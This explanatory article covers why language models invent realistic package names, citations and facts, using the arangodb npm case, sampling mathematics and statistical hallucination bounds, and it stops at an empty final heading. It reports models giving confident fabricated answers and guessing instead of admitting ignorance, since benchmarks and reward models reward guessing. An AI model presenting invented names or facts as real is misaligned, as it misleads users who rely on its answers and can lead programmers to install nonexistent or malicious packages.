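# Why Language Models Invent Realistic Names: What Fabricated Packages, Citations and Drugs Show About How They Generate Text

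## How a language model spells out a name, and three explanations of invented ones

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train these models on a very large body of writing, and chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. They sometimes produce false statements, or references to things that do not exist, as fluently as correct answers. People usually call such output hallucination. Invented names are a common example. A user asks for a software package, a journal article or a drug, and the model gives the name of one that does not exist.

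These invented names tend to look like real ones. A made-up package follows the naming habits of real packages, and a made-up citation has a title in the style of its field. This resemblance needs explaining because meaningless strings vastly outnumber strings that look like names. The explanation starts with how a model writes any name, real or invented.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, word pieces or short groups of characters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model processes those four tokens and has no direct access to the eight letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, how many Ds the word contains, and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of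 1. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

To write the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. The number T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and as T approaches zero the top token wins every time. A high temperature spreads the probability out. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities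 of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

This procedure does not check names against a list of existing ones. Some systems give the model a tool, such as a web search or a query to a package registry (a public catalogue from which programmers install packages by name), which supplies real names from outside. Without such a tool, the model produces real and invented names in the same way. Kalai and colleagues describe an alternative, a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator, which answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest. Such a system would never invent a package, but it could do very little of what people want from a language model.

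Language models are trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next in a document. This produces a base model, which continues text. Suppose three quarters of the install commands in the training text simply repeat the product's name, and nothing in the context distinguishes those cases from the others. The base model then does best by giving that pattern a probability of about three quarters. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies with which things occur. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards preferred answers.

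Reinforcement learning is part of the second stage, post-training, which makes the model follow instructions, answer questions and decline some of them. A post-trained model still writes names token by token, but the probabilities have changed, including the probability of beginning a reply with "I don't know".

### A package called arangodb

JavaScript programs connect to the database ArangoDB through a package that programmers install from the registry npm. The official package is called arangojs. In June 2023, *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) reported that ChatGPT had recommended a package called arangodb, which did not exist on npm. Lanyado, a security researcher, and his team had collected popular "how to" questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and put them to ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) through its programming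 interface. After each answer they asked for more packages that would do the same job, and ChatGPT suggested arangodb in reply to one of these follow-up questions. Lanyado then published a harmless package under that name, and ChatGPT recommended it again in a new conversation. A later news item, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, confirms that ChatGPT should have named arangojs.

A model may favor "arangodb" over the real name, "arangojs", because many JavaScript database packages are named after the product. The packages for MongoDB, Redis and MySQL are mongodb, redis and mysql. A model trained on thousands of install commands will have learned this pattern, and will have seen it far more often than the name of one less popular package.

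The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two influences can combine. Suppose the model has written "arango" and must choose the last piece. The habit alone gives "db" a probability of 75 per cent and "js", also a common ending for JavaScript packages, 12.5 per cent. A perfect memory of this one package would give "js" 100 per cent. In this example, the habit has four fifths of the weight and the memory one fifth.

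| Last piece | Habit alone | Memory alone | Combined | Combined, at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| db | 75% | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| js | 12.5% | 100% | 30% | 20% |
| anything else | 12.5% | 0% | 10% | 2% |

The model in this example is twice as likely to write the wrong name as the right one, even though it has some memory of the right one. That memory would need about 38 per cent of the weight for "js" to be equally likely. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the error from 60 to 78 per cent, and near zero the model writes "arangodb" every time. Kalai and colleagues mention randomness in sampling among the causes of hallucination that earlier work has proposed. It may well be one, but in this example the model produces the correct name only because sampling is random.

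A real network does not separate habit from memory the way the table's columns do, and the table also omits two features of Lanyado's conversation. His question contained the word "arangodb", which the model could have copied, and he asked for additional packages, which pushes the model beyond its first choice. Both would make the wrong name more likely even if naming habits had no effect.

A language model that invents a name is not picking letters at random. There are 26 to the power of 10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, strings of ten lower-case letters. If a program drew from them uniformly, almost none of its output would resemble a package name, and two independent draws would almost never match. Even among eight-letter strings, "arangodb" would turn up about once in 209 billion draws, yet ChatGPT produced it in two conversations.

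Whether a name counts as invented can also depend on when it is checked. The security company Socket lists an npm entry for arangodb. According to the entry's notice, npm's security team removed a package of that name for malicious code and left a placeholder. The publisher is not named there, so the package may have been Lanyado's own demonstration. Another developer has registered a harmless package called arangoql as a warning about hallucinated names. According to its description on Socket's *arangoql* page, anyone who installed it on a model's advice probably wanted arangojs. Both names now have registry entries, although neither is a working client from ArangoDB's makers.

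### The systematic part and the arbitrary part

All names have a systematic part, which can be predicted from a convention, and an arbitrary part, which can only be memorised. In this example, anyone who knows ArangoDB and has seen other JavaScript packages could guess that its package name begins with "arango". But they couldn't work out from general knowledge of packages that it ends in "js", because its makers could just as well have chosen "db" or "-client".

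Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction for facts in general. Spelling follows patterns, and models make few spelling mistakes, but birthdays are arbitrary. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model got the systematic part right each time, giving a possible date in the requested format, but got the arbitrary part, the date itself, wrong.

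A package ending has only a handful of candidates, one of them much more likely than the rest, whereas a birthday has 365 candidates with little to favor any of them. A model that fills gaps with its best guess will therefore repeat the same package ending but give varied birthdays. Since one mechanism can produce both patterns, we shouldn't infer conviction from the repetition or carelessness from the variation.

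### What to call it

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In computer vision, the word was once neutral or even positive. From around 2000, "face hallucination" meant adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the word when an older type of language model generated an incorrect citation link, so one of the earliest uses in the modern sense described an invented reference. The press adopted the word after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

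"Hallucination" now usually means a false statement, or a reference to something nonexistent, that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues use a similar definition, a plausible falsehood, but also mention another, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. These two definitions differ when a model recommends a package that existed when the training data was collected but has since disappeared from the registry. The recommendation is false but grounded in the training data, so it is a hallucination only if the term means a plausible falsehood. Hallucinations can also be "intrinsic", contradicting the user's prompt, or "extrinsic", contradicting the training data or the outside world. Invented names are almost all extrinsic.

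Many writers dislike the word "hallucination" because it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", which memory researchers use for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients with surgically divided brains in the 1970s, used it more broadly, for the causal stories that the left hemisphere made up about behaviour the right hemisphere had started. In both senses, confabulation fills a gap with something coherent, which is a fair description of inventing a package.

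In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the University of Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that language models produce bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it, and a person who hallucinates tries to perceive the world but misrepresents it. On their view a language model does neither, because it is designed to produce text that looks like a true statement. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that model output is at least soft bullshit, but they defend the hard version more tentatively because it depends on whether one can credit a model with intentions, for instance through the purposes of its designers.

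One reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that a language model is not one. This weakens the hard version, but the soft version survives because it requires only a lack of concern for truth. However, a thermometer also lacks that concern and is mostly right, so indifference cannot be what makes a package name false. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how people judge model reliability, notes in its review of earlier work that models carry some usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so their indifference does not seem to be total. "Hallucination" remains the standard term, and it does little harm as long as nobody takes it to imply a mind that sees things.

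### Two questions and three explanations

"Why did ChatGPT invent a package?" combines two questions. The first is why the model produced "arangodb" rather than "qzvkhwjx" or the name of some unrelated package. The second is why it gave a name at all when it did not have the right one. An explanation can answer one of these without answering the other. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* sorts existing explanations into a statistical account, a proof from the theory of computation that no model can avoid hallucination on every input, and an account that attributes hallucination to post-training. All three address why errors happen, but none explains why the errors look so much like the real thing.

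Composition is an explanation of the form that invented names take. In this account, a model assembles them from learned parts and conventions, by the same process that produces its correct names. The result is right when the convention matches the real name, as with redis, and wrong when it doesn't, as with arangojs, so an error requires no separate malfunction.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He called the models "dream machines" and said that the prompt starts the dream, the result is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is factually wrong. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he regarded this as the models' great strength, not a bug. He contrasted them with search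 engines, which don't dream because they only return what is already stored.

An older, less friendly version of the composition explanation comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine and without any reference to meaning. This describes "arango" plus "db" almost literally. But composition needs neither the claim that models lack meaning altogether nor the claim that the stitching is haphazard. It requires only that the same process assembles true and false names. "Haphazardly" also fits the evidence badly, because invented names are strikingly orderly.

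Another explanation for the form of invented names is faulty recall, in which the model retrieves a particular real item with errors or puts it in the wrong place. Nobody disputes that models store particular items. Bender and colleagues themselves cite work that extracted personal information from a model's training data, and larger models were more vulnerable to this than smaller ones. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get an often-mentioned fact wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. If models can store items to different degrees, we would expect them to sometimes retrieve most of a real name, with a piece that is missing or comes from a similar name.

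Hardly anyone defends faulty recall as a general theory of invented names. Lanyado comes closest, but he suggested two causes for his results without choosing between them. One was that ChatGPT extrapolates a reasonable package name from what it has seen on code-sharing sites, which is composition. The other was old data. GPT-3.5's training material ended in September 2021, so the model might recommend a package that had since disappeared. Lanyado checked only whether a package existed at the time of the test, so his results fit either cause. Karpathy's remark also fits both explanations, because he describes the model as dreaming from a "hazy recollection of its training documents".

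A second example from Lanyado, who continued the work at another security firm, shows the wrong-place variety more clearly. Models repeatedly told Python programmers to install huggingface-cli. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* explains that a tool with that name exists, but it comes as an optional part of a package called huggingface_hub. The models gave the tool's exact name where the package's name belonged. The same explanation could apply to arangodb, which is the product's own name in lower case.

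So the two explanations can overlap. One workable way to tell them apart is to ask whether the model would still have produced the name if one particular item had been missing from its training data. If the name would have changed, that item was the source, and faulty recall is the better description. If the model would have learned the same habit from any of a thousand similar names, composition is the better description. Researchers can run this test on small models with controlled training data, but nobody can run it on ChatGPT.

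Another explanation, failure to abstain, addresses why a model gives a name at all when it lacks the fact, which is that nothing stops it from answering. Kalai and colleagues make this argument most strongly. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better policy. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They describe models tuned for high scores on such tests as always in "test-taking" mode.

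Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, and "I don't know" is the better reply. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the incentive to guess returns.

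Test scores do not train a model directly, so they may not shape its behaviour this strongly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct influence. During post-training, many developers use a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements of answer quality. Human judges often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The reward model learns this preference, so a plausible fabrication scores higher than an admission of ignorance. The birthday test fits this explanation well, because DeepSeek-V3 gave a date three times despite being instructed to answer only if the date was known.

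Bad incentives seem to be a good explanation of why invention survives post-training, but a weaker one of why it arises. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which post-training reduced hallucination, and they hold that base models will hallucinate to some extent for statistical reasons before anybody grades an answer. The account also doesn't explain why the inventions look plausible. The paper's mathematics starts with a set of "plausible" strings and divides them into valid ones and errors, so the theory can't explain why the errors are plausible because it assumes that they are.

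Failure to abstain is therefore compatible with the other two explanations. A complete account of arangodb must explain both why ChatGPT answered at all and why it gave that particular string. Composition and faulty recall are competing explanations of any single name, though one may turn out to be right about packages and the other about citations.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about four things researchers can measure: how close invented names are to real ones, whether a model repeats them, whether separate models agree on them, and what happens inside the model as it writes them.

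| | Composition | Faulty recall | Failure to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to real names | Shares parts and style with many real names; need not be near any single one | Very near one particular real name, or identical to one from another place or time | No prediction |
| Repetition | High where one convention dominates, low where the arbitrary part is wide open | High, with the same error each time | The same questions draw an invention again; the name may vary |
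| Agreement between models | High where the convention is strong, since models learn from similar text | High only where models stored the same item and distort it alike | Models invent on the same questions, with no reason to choose the same name |
| Internal signals | Activity for parts and conventions, much as for a correct name | A trace of one specific item | A signal of not knowing that is absent, or too weak to stop the answer |

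Some of these predictions are easier to misread than they look. Closeness is usually measured by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The distance from arangodb to arangojs is only 2, out of eight characters, which looks like faulty recall. But the six letters they share were already in Lanyado's question, and any name that began with arango and ended in a two-letter suffix, such as arangoql, would have come equally close. Closeness supports faulty recall only when it exceeds what shared naming conventions would produce anyway, so a count of near misses needs a baseline. Tokens complicate the measure further, because a model that writes in pieces is more likely to swap a whole piece than to get one letter wrong, as a person who half remembers a name may do.

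Agreement between models also needs careful interpretation. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama, Meta's model, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three were wrong about both the title and the year. No two models gave the same title, but each title is plausible for a dissertation in that field and contains the word "Learning". Composition predicts this pattern when the systematic part of a name is strong and the arbitrary part is large. Faulty recall could also explain it if each model had drawn on a different real dissertation, and the only way to find out is to search for a close match to each title.

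Internal signals come closest to settling which explanation is right, because they do not depend on how the finished name looks. In its strongest form, the composition explanation holds that a model produces real and invented names in the same way, and that only luck makes some of them real. This is false if the model's internal activity contains a usable signal of whether it is familiar with a name. The model might still answer despite that signal. Composition would then remain a good explanation of the invented name's form, and failure to abstain would explain why the name reached the user.

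## Statistical theory: why learning the pattern of true statements produces false ones

Even a language model trained only on true statements can be expected to produce some false ones, and one can estimate how many by counting. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this for an idealised model in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and several later papers extend or test the result. The result is much more relevant to why a model gives a name at all when it lacks the right one than to why the name looks real.

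### What the training sample misses

Probabilities that predict text well can produce false statements when a program uses them to generate text. The standard example in this theory is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But a program that used the same probabilities to compose whole sentences about named people and their lunches would write mostly falsehoods.

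Kalai and Vempala analyze a simplified setting with no user prompts. There is a large, finite set of plausible statements, each either true or false. A distribution p gives the probability that a newly written document contains each statement, and false statements have probability zero. The training sample is n documents, drawn independently from p, with at most one statement in each. The model is another distribution, g, over the same statements, and its hallucination rate is the total probability that g gives to the false ones.

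The sample won't contain every true statement. The missing mass is the probability, under p, that the next document contains a statement the sample lacks. Computing it exactly requires knowing p, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, which he owed to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of singletons, statements that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

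Suppose there are 10,000 documents with one fact each, and 2,000 of those facts appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next document contains a new fact, is 2,000/10,000, or 20 per cent. If we remove one document at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its fact is absent from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once, which happens 2,000 times in 10,000. The estimate is the same whether the other 8,000 documents contain 4,000 facts twice each or a single fact 8,000 times.

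A fact can appear just once even in a sample as large as the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates from training text, and that minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. In many collections, such as those that follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows.

### Why a calibrated model invents

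Calibration here applies to whole statements, grouped so that the model gives every statement in a group the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average of the true probabilities p. This is a weak requirement. A forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, and so is a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability. Miscalibration ranges from 0 to 1 and is half the sum, over all statements, of the absolute differences between the model's probability g and the group average.

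Kalai and Vempala avoided working with tokens because a model can be calibrated token by token without hallucination being a major problem. Trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two, are an example. They mostly wrote gibberish, which makes no recognisable claim that could be false.

Now take the sample with a missing mass of 20 per cent. A calibrated model has to give at least about 20 per cent of its probability to statements outside the sample, because new ones turn up that often. But the sample holds no clue about which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore lands on falsehoods. Formally, with probability at least 1 − δ,

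hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The number s measures how rare true statements are, with at most e^(−s) of them for each false one. The values in the table are for δ = 1 per cent and a million false statements for each true one.

| Term | What it stands for | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | The estimated missing mass | 20% |
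| Miscalibration | The gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies | 0, for a calibrated model |
| 3e^(−s)/δ | True statements the model might hit by luck, and similar small losses | 0.03 points |
| √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) | Error in the Good-Turing estimate | 6.2 points |

The hallucination rate in this example is at least 13.8 per cent. With a million documents and the same share of singletons, the sampling error shrinks to 0.6 percentage points and the lower bound rises to just over 19 per cent. The bound can't rise much further, because Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. In the example, that model would output a fact from its sample 80 per cent of the time and a random unseen statement the rest of the time.

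The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, though writing this way can lead it into a sentence that it has no true way to finish. A series of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole texts, so a system that generated each name all at once would be subject to the same bound.

### Where names break the assumption

The proof assumes what Kalai and Vempala call regularity, which means that, given the training sample, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability. They therefore limit the theory to arbitrary facts. There is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, because it can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

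The assumption fails for the systematic part of a package name, because arangodb is far more likely than qzvkhwjx. It fits the arbitrary part much better, though even there some endings are more common than others.

Kalai and Vempala allow an unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which multiplies the term 3e^(−s)/δ by r. For names, r can be very large. Suppose one unseen string in a million is a real package, but a string that follows the usual naming habit has a 75 per cent chance of being one. Then r is 750,000, the term grows from 0.0003 to 225, and the bound rules out nothing. Kalai and Vempala anticipated this kind of problem. They remark that r becomes prohibitively large if many people eat predictable lunches, and that models might then hallucinate less because they could learn the habits.

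Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, under which a model has practically no chance of stating a new truth. They define a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle, each with a probability of truth between α and β. Among the frontier statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of truths to falsehoods then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β), whatever the training method. For example, if a naming habit holds for three quarters of unseen packages, a model that follows it makes, on average, three correct guesses for every invention. In their experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries. This is what we would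 expect if models compose names, since the same process would get some unseen names right and others wrong.

Few citations should be singletons, because authors, universities and indexes all list the same publications. Kalai and Vempala conclude that hallucinating citations is not statistically necessary, and suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many. The same reasoning probably applies to arangojs, which must appear in many install commands. If so, its absence from the training data can't be why ChatGPT recommended arangodb.

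### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues widened the theory in 2025 by relating writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, picked as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors, picked uniformly from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. One accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the set of valid texts, then

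error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − |V|/|E| − miscalibration.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that it accepts is no greater than the probability that the model writes one of those errors. The judge also rejects some valid texts. If the model is calibrated, rejected texts are as common in its output as in the training distribution. The valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, and the rest are errors. The share of errors accepted plus the share of valid texts rejected is therefore at most the model's error rate plus the small terms. Errors and valid texts each make up half the test, so the judge's error rate on the test is half that sum, which gives the factor of 2. A model that misjudges 10 per cent of the test must get at least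 about 20 per cent of its own output wrong.

Miscalibration in this formula is the difference between the total probability that the training distribution gives to the accepted texts and the total that the model gives them. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would make that adjustment.

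This approach helps because researchers have studied errors of judgement for decades and know what causes them. Even a model that is good at judging spelling cannot judge a birthday it has never seen. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the singleton bound that includes prompts and the reply "I don't know". In this version, a singleton is a question that appears with a real answer exactly once in the N training examples. The error rate is at least the singleton rate, minus 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus miscalibration. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

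The new form matters for facts with few alternatives. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the term for lucky hits subtracts only half a percentage point. In the 2024 bound, at 99 per cent confidence, it would subtract 82 points, more than cancelling a singleton rate of 20 per cent. But the new form has a larger sampling term, which falls to 1.5 points only when N reaches 100 million.

A model can also misclassify statements because it cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end in "her mind", and the same sentence with "He", which should end in "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. Other causes are errors in the training data, questions unlike those in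 training, and problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher.

Poor judgement is the more promising explanation for arangodb. A model that gives arangodb more probability than arangojs judges package names badly, so the reduction applies even if arangojs is common in the training data. But this mostly leaves open why the model judges that name badly, which the naming habit explains better than anything in the theorem.

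### Why the guessing survives training

These bounds apply to the base model. Post-training could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. It often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests described earlier, which reward guessing because they give no credit for that reply.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of this work published in *Nature*, added evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

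They also tested a precaution on four leading models of 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they conflict. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. They then stated in each question how much credit an abstention would earn. With these rules stated, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better answer instead of abstaining. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

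This shows that the scoring rule can determine which system looks better. Testing whether past scoring rules led any model to invent names would require comparing models trained under different rules. The models' overconfidence is still striking, because they guessed too often even though they had instructions on when to abstain.

### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration mostly doesn't let a model avoid hallucinating. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training sample. Since everything in the sample is true, a model can only hallucinate by innovating. They prove that the converse, that a model that innovates must hallucinate, almost holds too.

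Suppose a model gives some probability to a statement that was not in its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the chance that this one is true is at most K/|U|. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the chance that it is false, and therefore that the model can generate a falsehood, is at least 99.9999 per cent. Almost everything new that the model writes is also false, since with 99 per cent confidence, at least 99.99 per cent of the probability it gives to unseen statements falls on false ones.

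This proof doesn't depend on calibration or on the size of the training sample. Kalai and Vempala needed the second half of their regularity assumption, equal expected probabilities, to stop their error term from growing with the sample. Without it, their result leaves open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps innovating. The same holds for a model with a search tool, since one can treat the retrieved documents as an addition to the sample, and the system may still go beyond them.

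But the result depends on the same assumption about unseen statements, and names weaken it in the same way. Das and Srivastava extend their proof to cases where some unseen statements are up to r times as likely to be true as the average. With r at 750,000, as in the package example, the guaranteed probability of a hallucination drops from 99.9999 to 25 per cent, which is the chance that a habit that holds three times in four fails in a given case.

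### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they controlled. They began with a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it, and trained it on records from the film database IMDb. Each record lists an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more often than others, following a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and could set the share of singletons anywhere from near zero to near 100 per cent by changing the distribution's shape. In this first test, each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000.

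The share of false records rose roughly in a straight line with the share of singletons, from about 0 per cent when there were none to about 50 per cent when every record was a singleton. The bound allows a rate this far below the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the share of singletons.

These false records are also examples of composition. A bigram model can only join pairs it has seen. It may follow an actor with a real co-star, then follow the co-star with a film the co-star made with somebody else. The resulting record is false even though every neighbouring pair in it is genuine.

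Miao and Kearns then changed the calibration while holding the singletons fixed. They gave extra weight to some training records, which made the model overconfident about them. In bigram models trained on 5,000 records, giving extra weight to 312 of them (about 6 per cent) halved the rate of false records in some cases. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to every record, because the probabilities then returned to their original values.

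They repeated the work by further training four larger models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on made-up biographies. Singleton rates in the training data ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent, and the models again generated fewer false biographies when there were fewer singletons. In T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

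In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. The evidence is therefore stronger for the link between singletons and invention than for repetition as a remedy. The test would also be more convincing if it were more independent of the theory. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

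Das and Srivastava repeated the simplest version of the experiment with 10,000 seven-part biographical records. Every record their models generated that wasn't in the training sample was false. They also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, and had a person and four language models judge whether each new text could be a review. The share of rejected texts rose and fell with the share of new texts. This is weaker support for the theory, because a text can pass as a review and still be false.

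### Breadth against validity

A separate line of work drops the assumption that unseen statements are all alike. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that sees more and more examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, and is never told which strings fall outside it. As Das and Srivastava summarise it, results from the 1960s had shown that such a learner cannot in general identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point where it produces new strings that all belong to the language, which is possible because the language has structure.

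A learner that avoids every error may miss part of what is valid. Suppose it has seen the numbers 4, 8 and 12, and the hidden set is either the even numbers or the multiples of 4. If it produces only multiples of 4, it is always right, but it misses numbers such as 2 and 6 if the hidden set is the even numbers. It could cover both possibilities by producing all even numbers, but half of them would be wrong if the hidden set is the multiples of 4. In this small case, 6 might appear later and show that the set is the even numbers. According to Kalai and colleagues, work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) shows that the dilemma remains for broad classes of languages. A model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

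Package names follow patterns more than arbitrary facts do, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but they don't follow an exact rule as the even numbers do. A model could avoid most invented names by recommending only packages it has seen many times, but it would then leave out many real ones. Users who ask for less common packages should therefore expect more invented names.

### Objections

The 2025 version of the theory accounts for the prompts people give language models, but its result is an average over many questions, so a programmer can't use it to determine whether the answer about ArangoDB is false. The questions people ask also differ from those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect this difference to raise the error rate, which seems right, but it also makes the singleton rate at best a rough guide to how often users will see errors.

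The theory also counts a statement as true only if it appears in the source of the training documents. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that if a model trains on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. They reply that realistic conditions could only make matters worse. This is convincing for errors in the training data, but less convincing for true statements from outside the source. For example, the theory would count the name of a package registered last week as an invention.

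The most serious objection is that the chatbots people use are not calibrated. The bound subtracts miscalibration, so the minimum hallucination rate it implies for a post-trained model may fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala accept this, and say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, despite their paper's title. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues list inevitability among the misconceptions about hallucination, because a model can abstain. In the *Nature* version, they go further and argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated. Abstaining is also compatible with the theorem about innovation if "I don't know" occurs in the training text, because a model that gave this reply whenever it would otherwise produce a statement from outside that text would not be innovating.

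The theory is therefore strongest for base models and arbitrary facts. Outsiders can't check a commercial chatbot's measured rate of invented packages against the bound, because they don't know the singleton rate or the miscalibration.

### The rate of invention and its form

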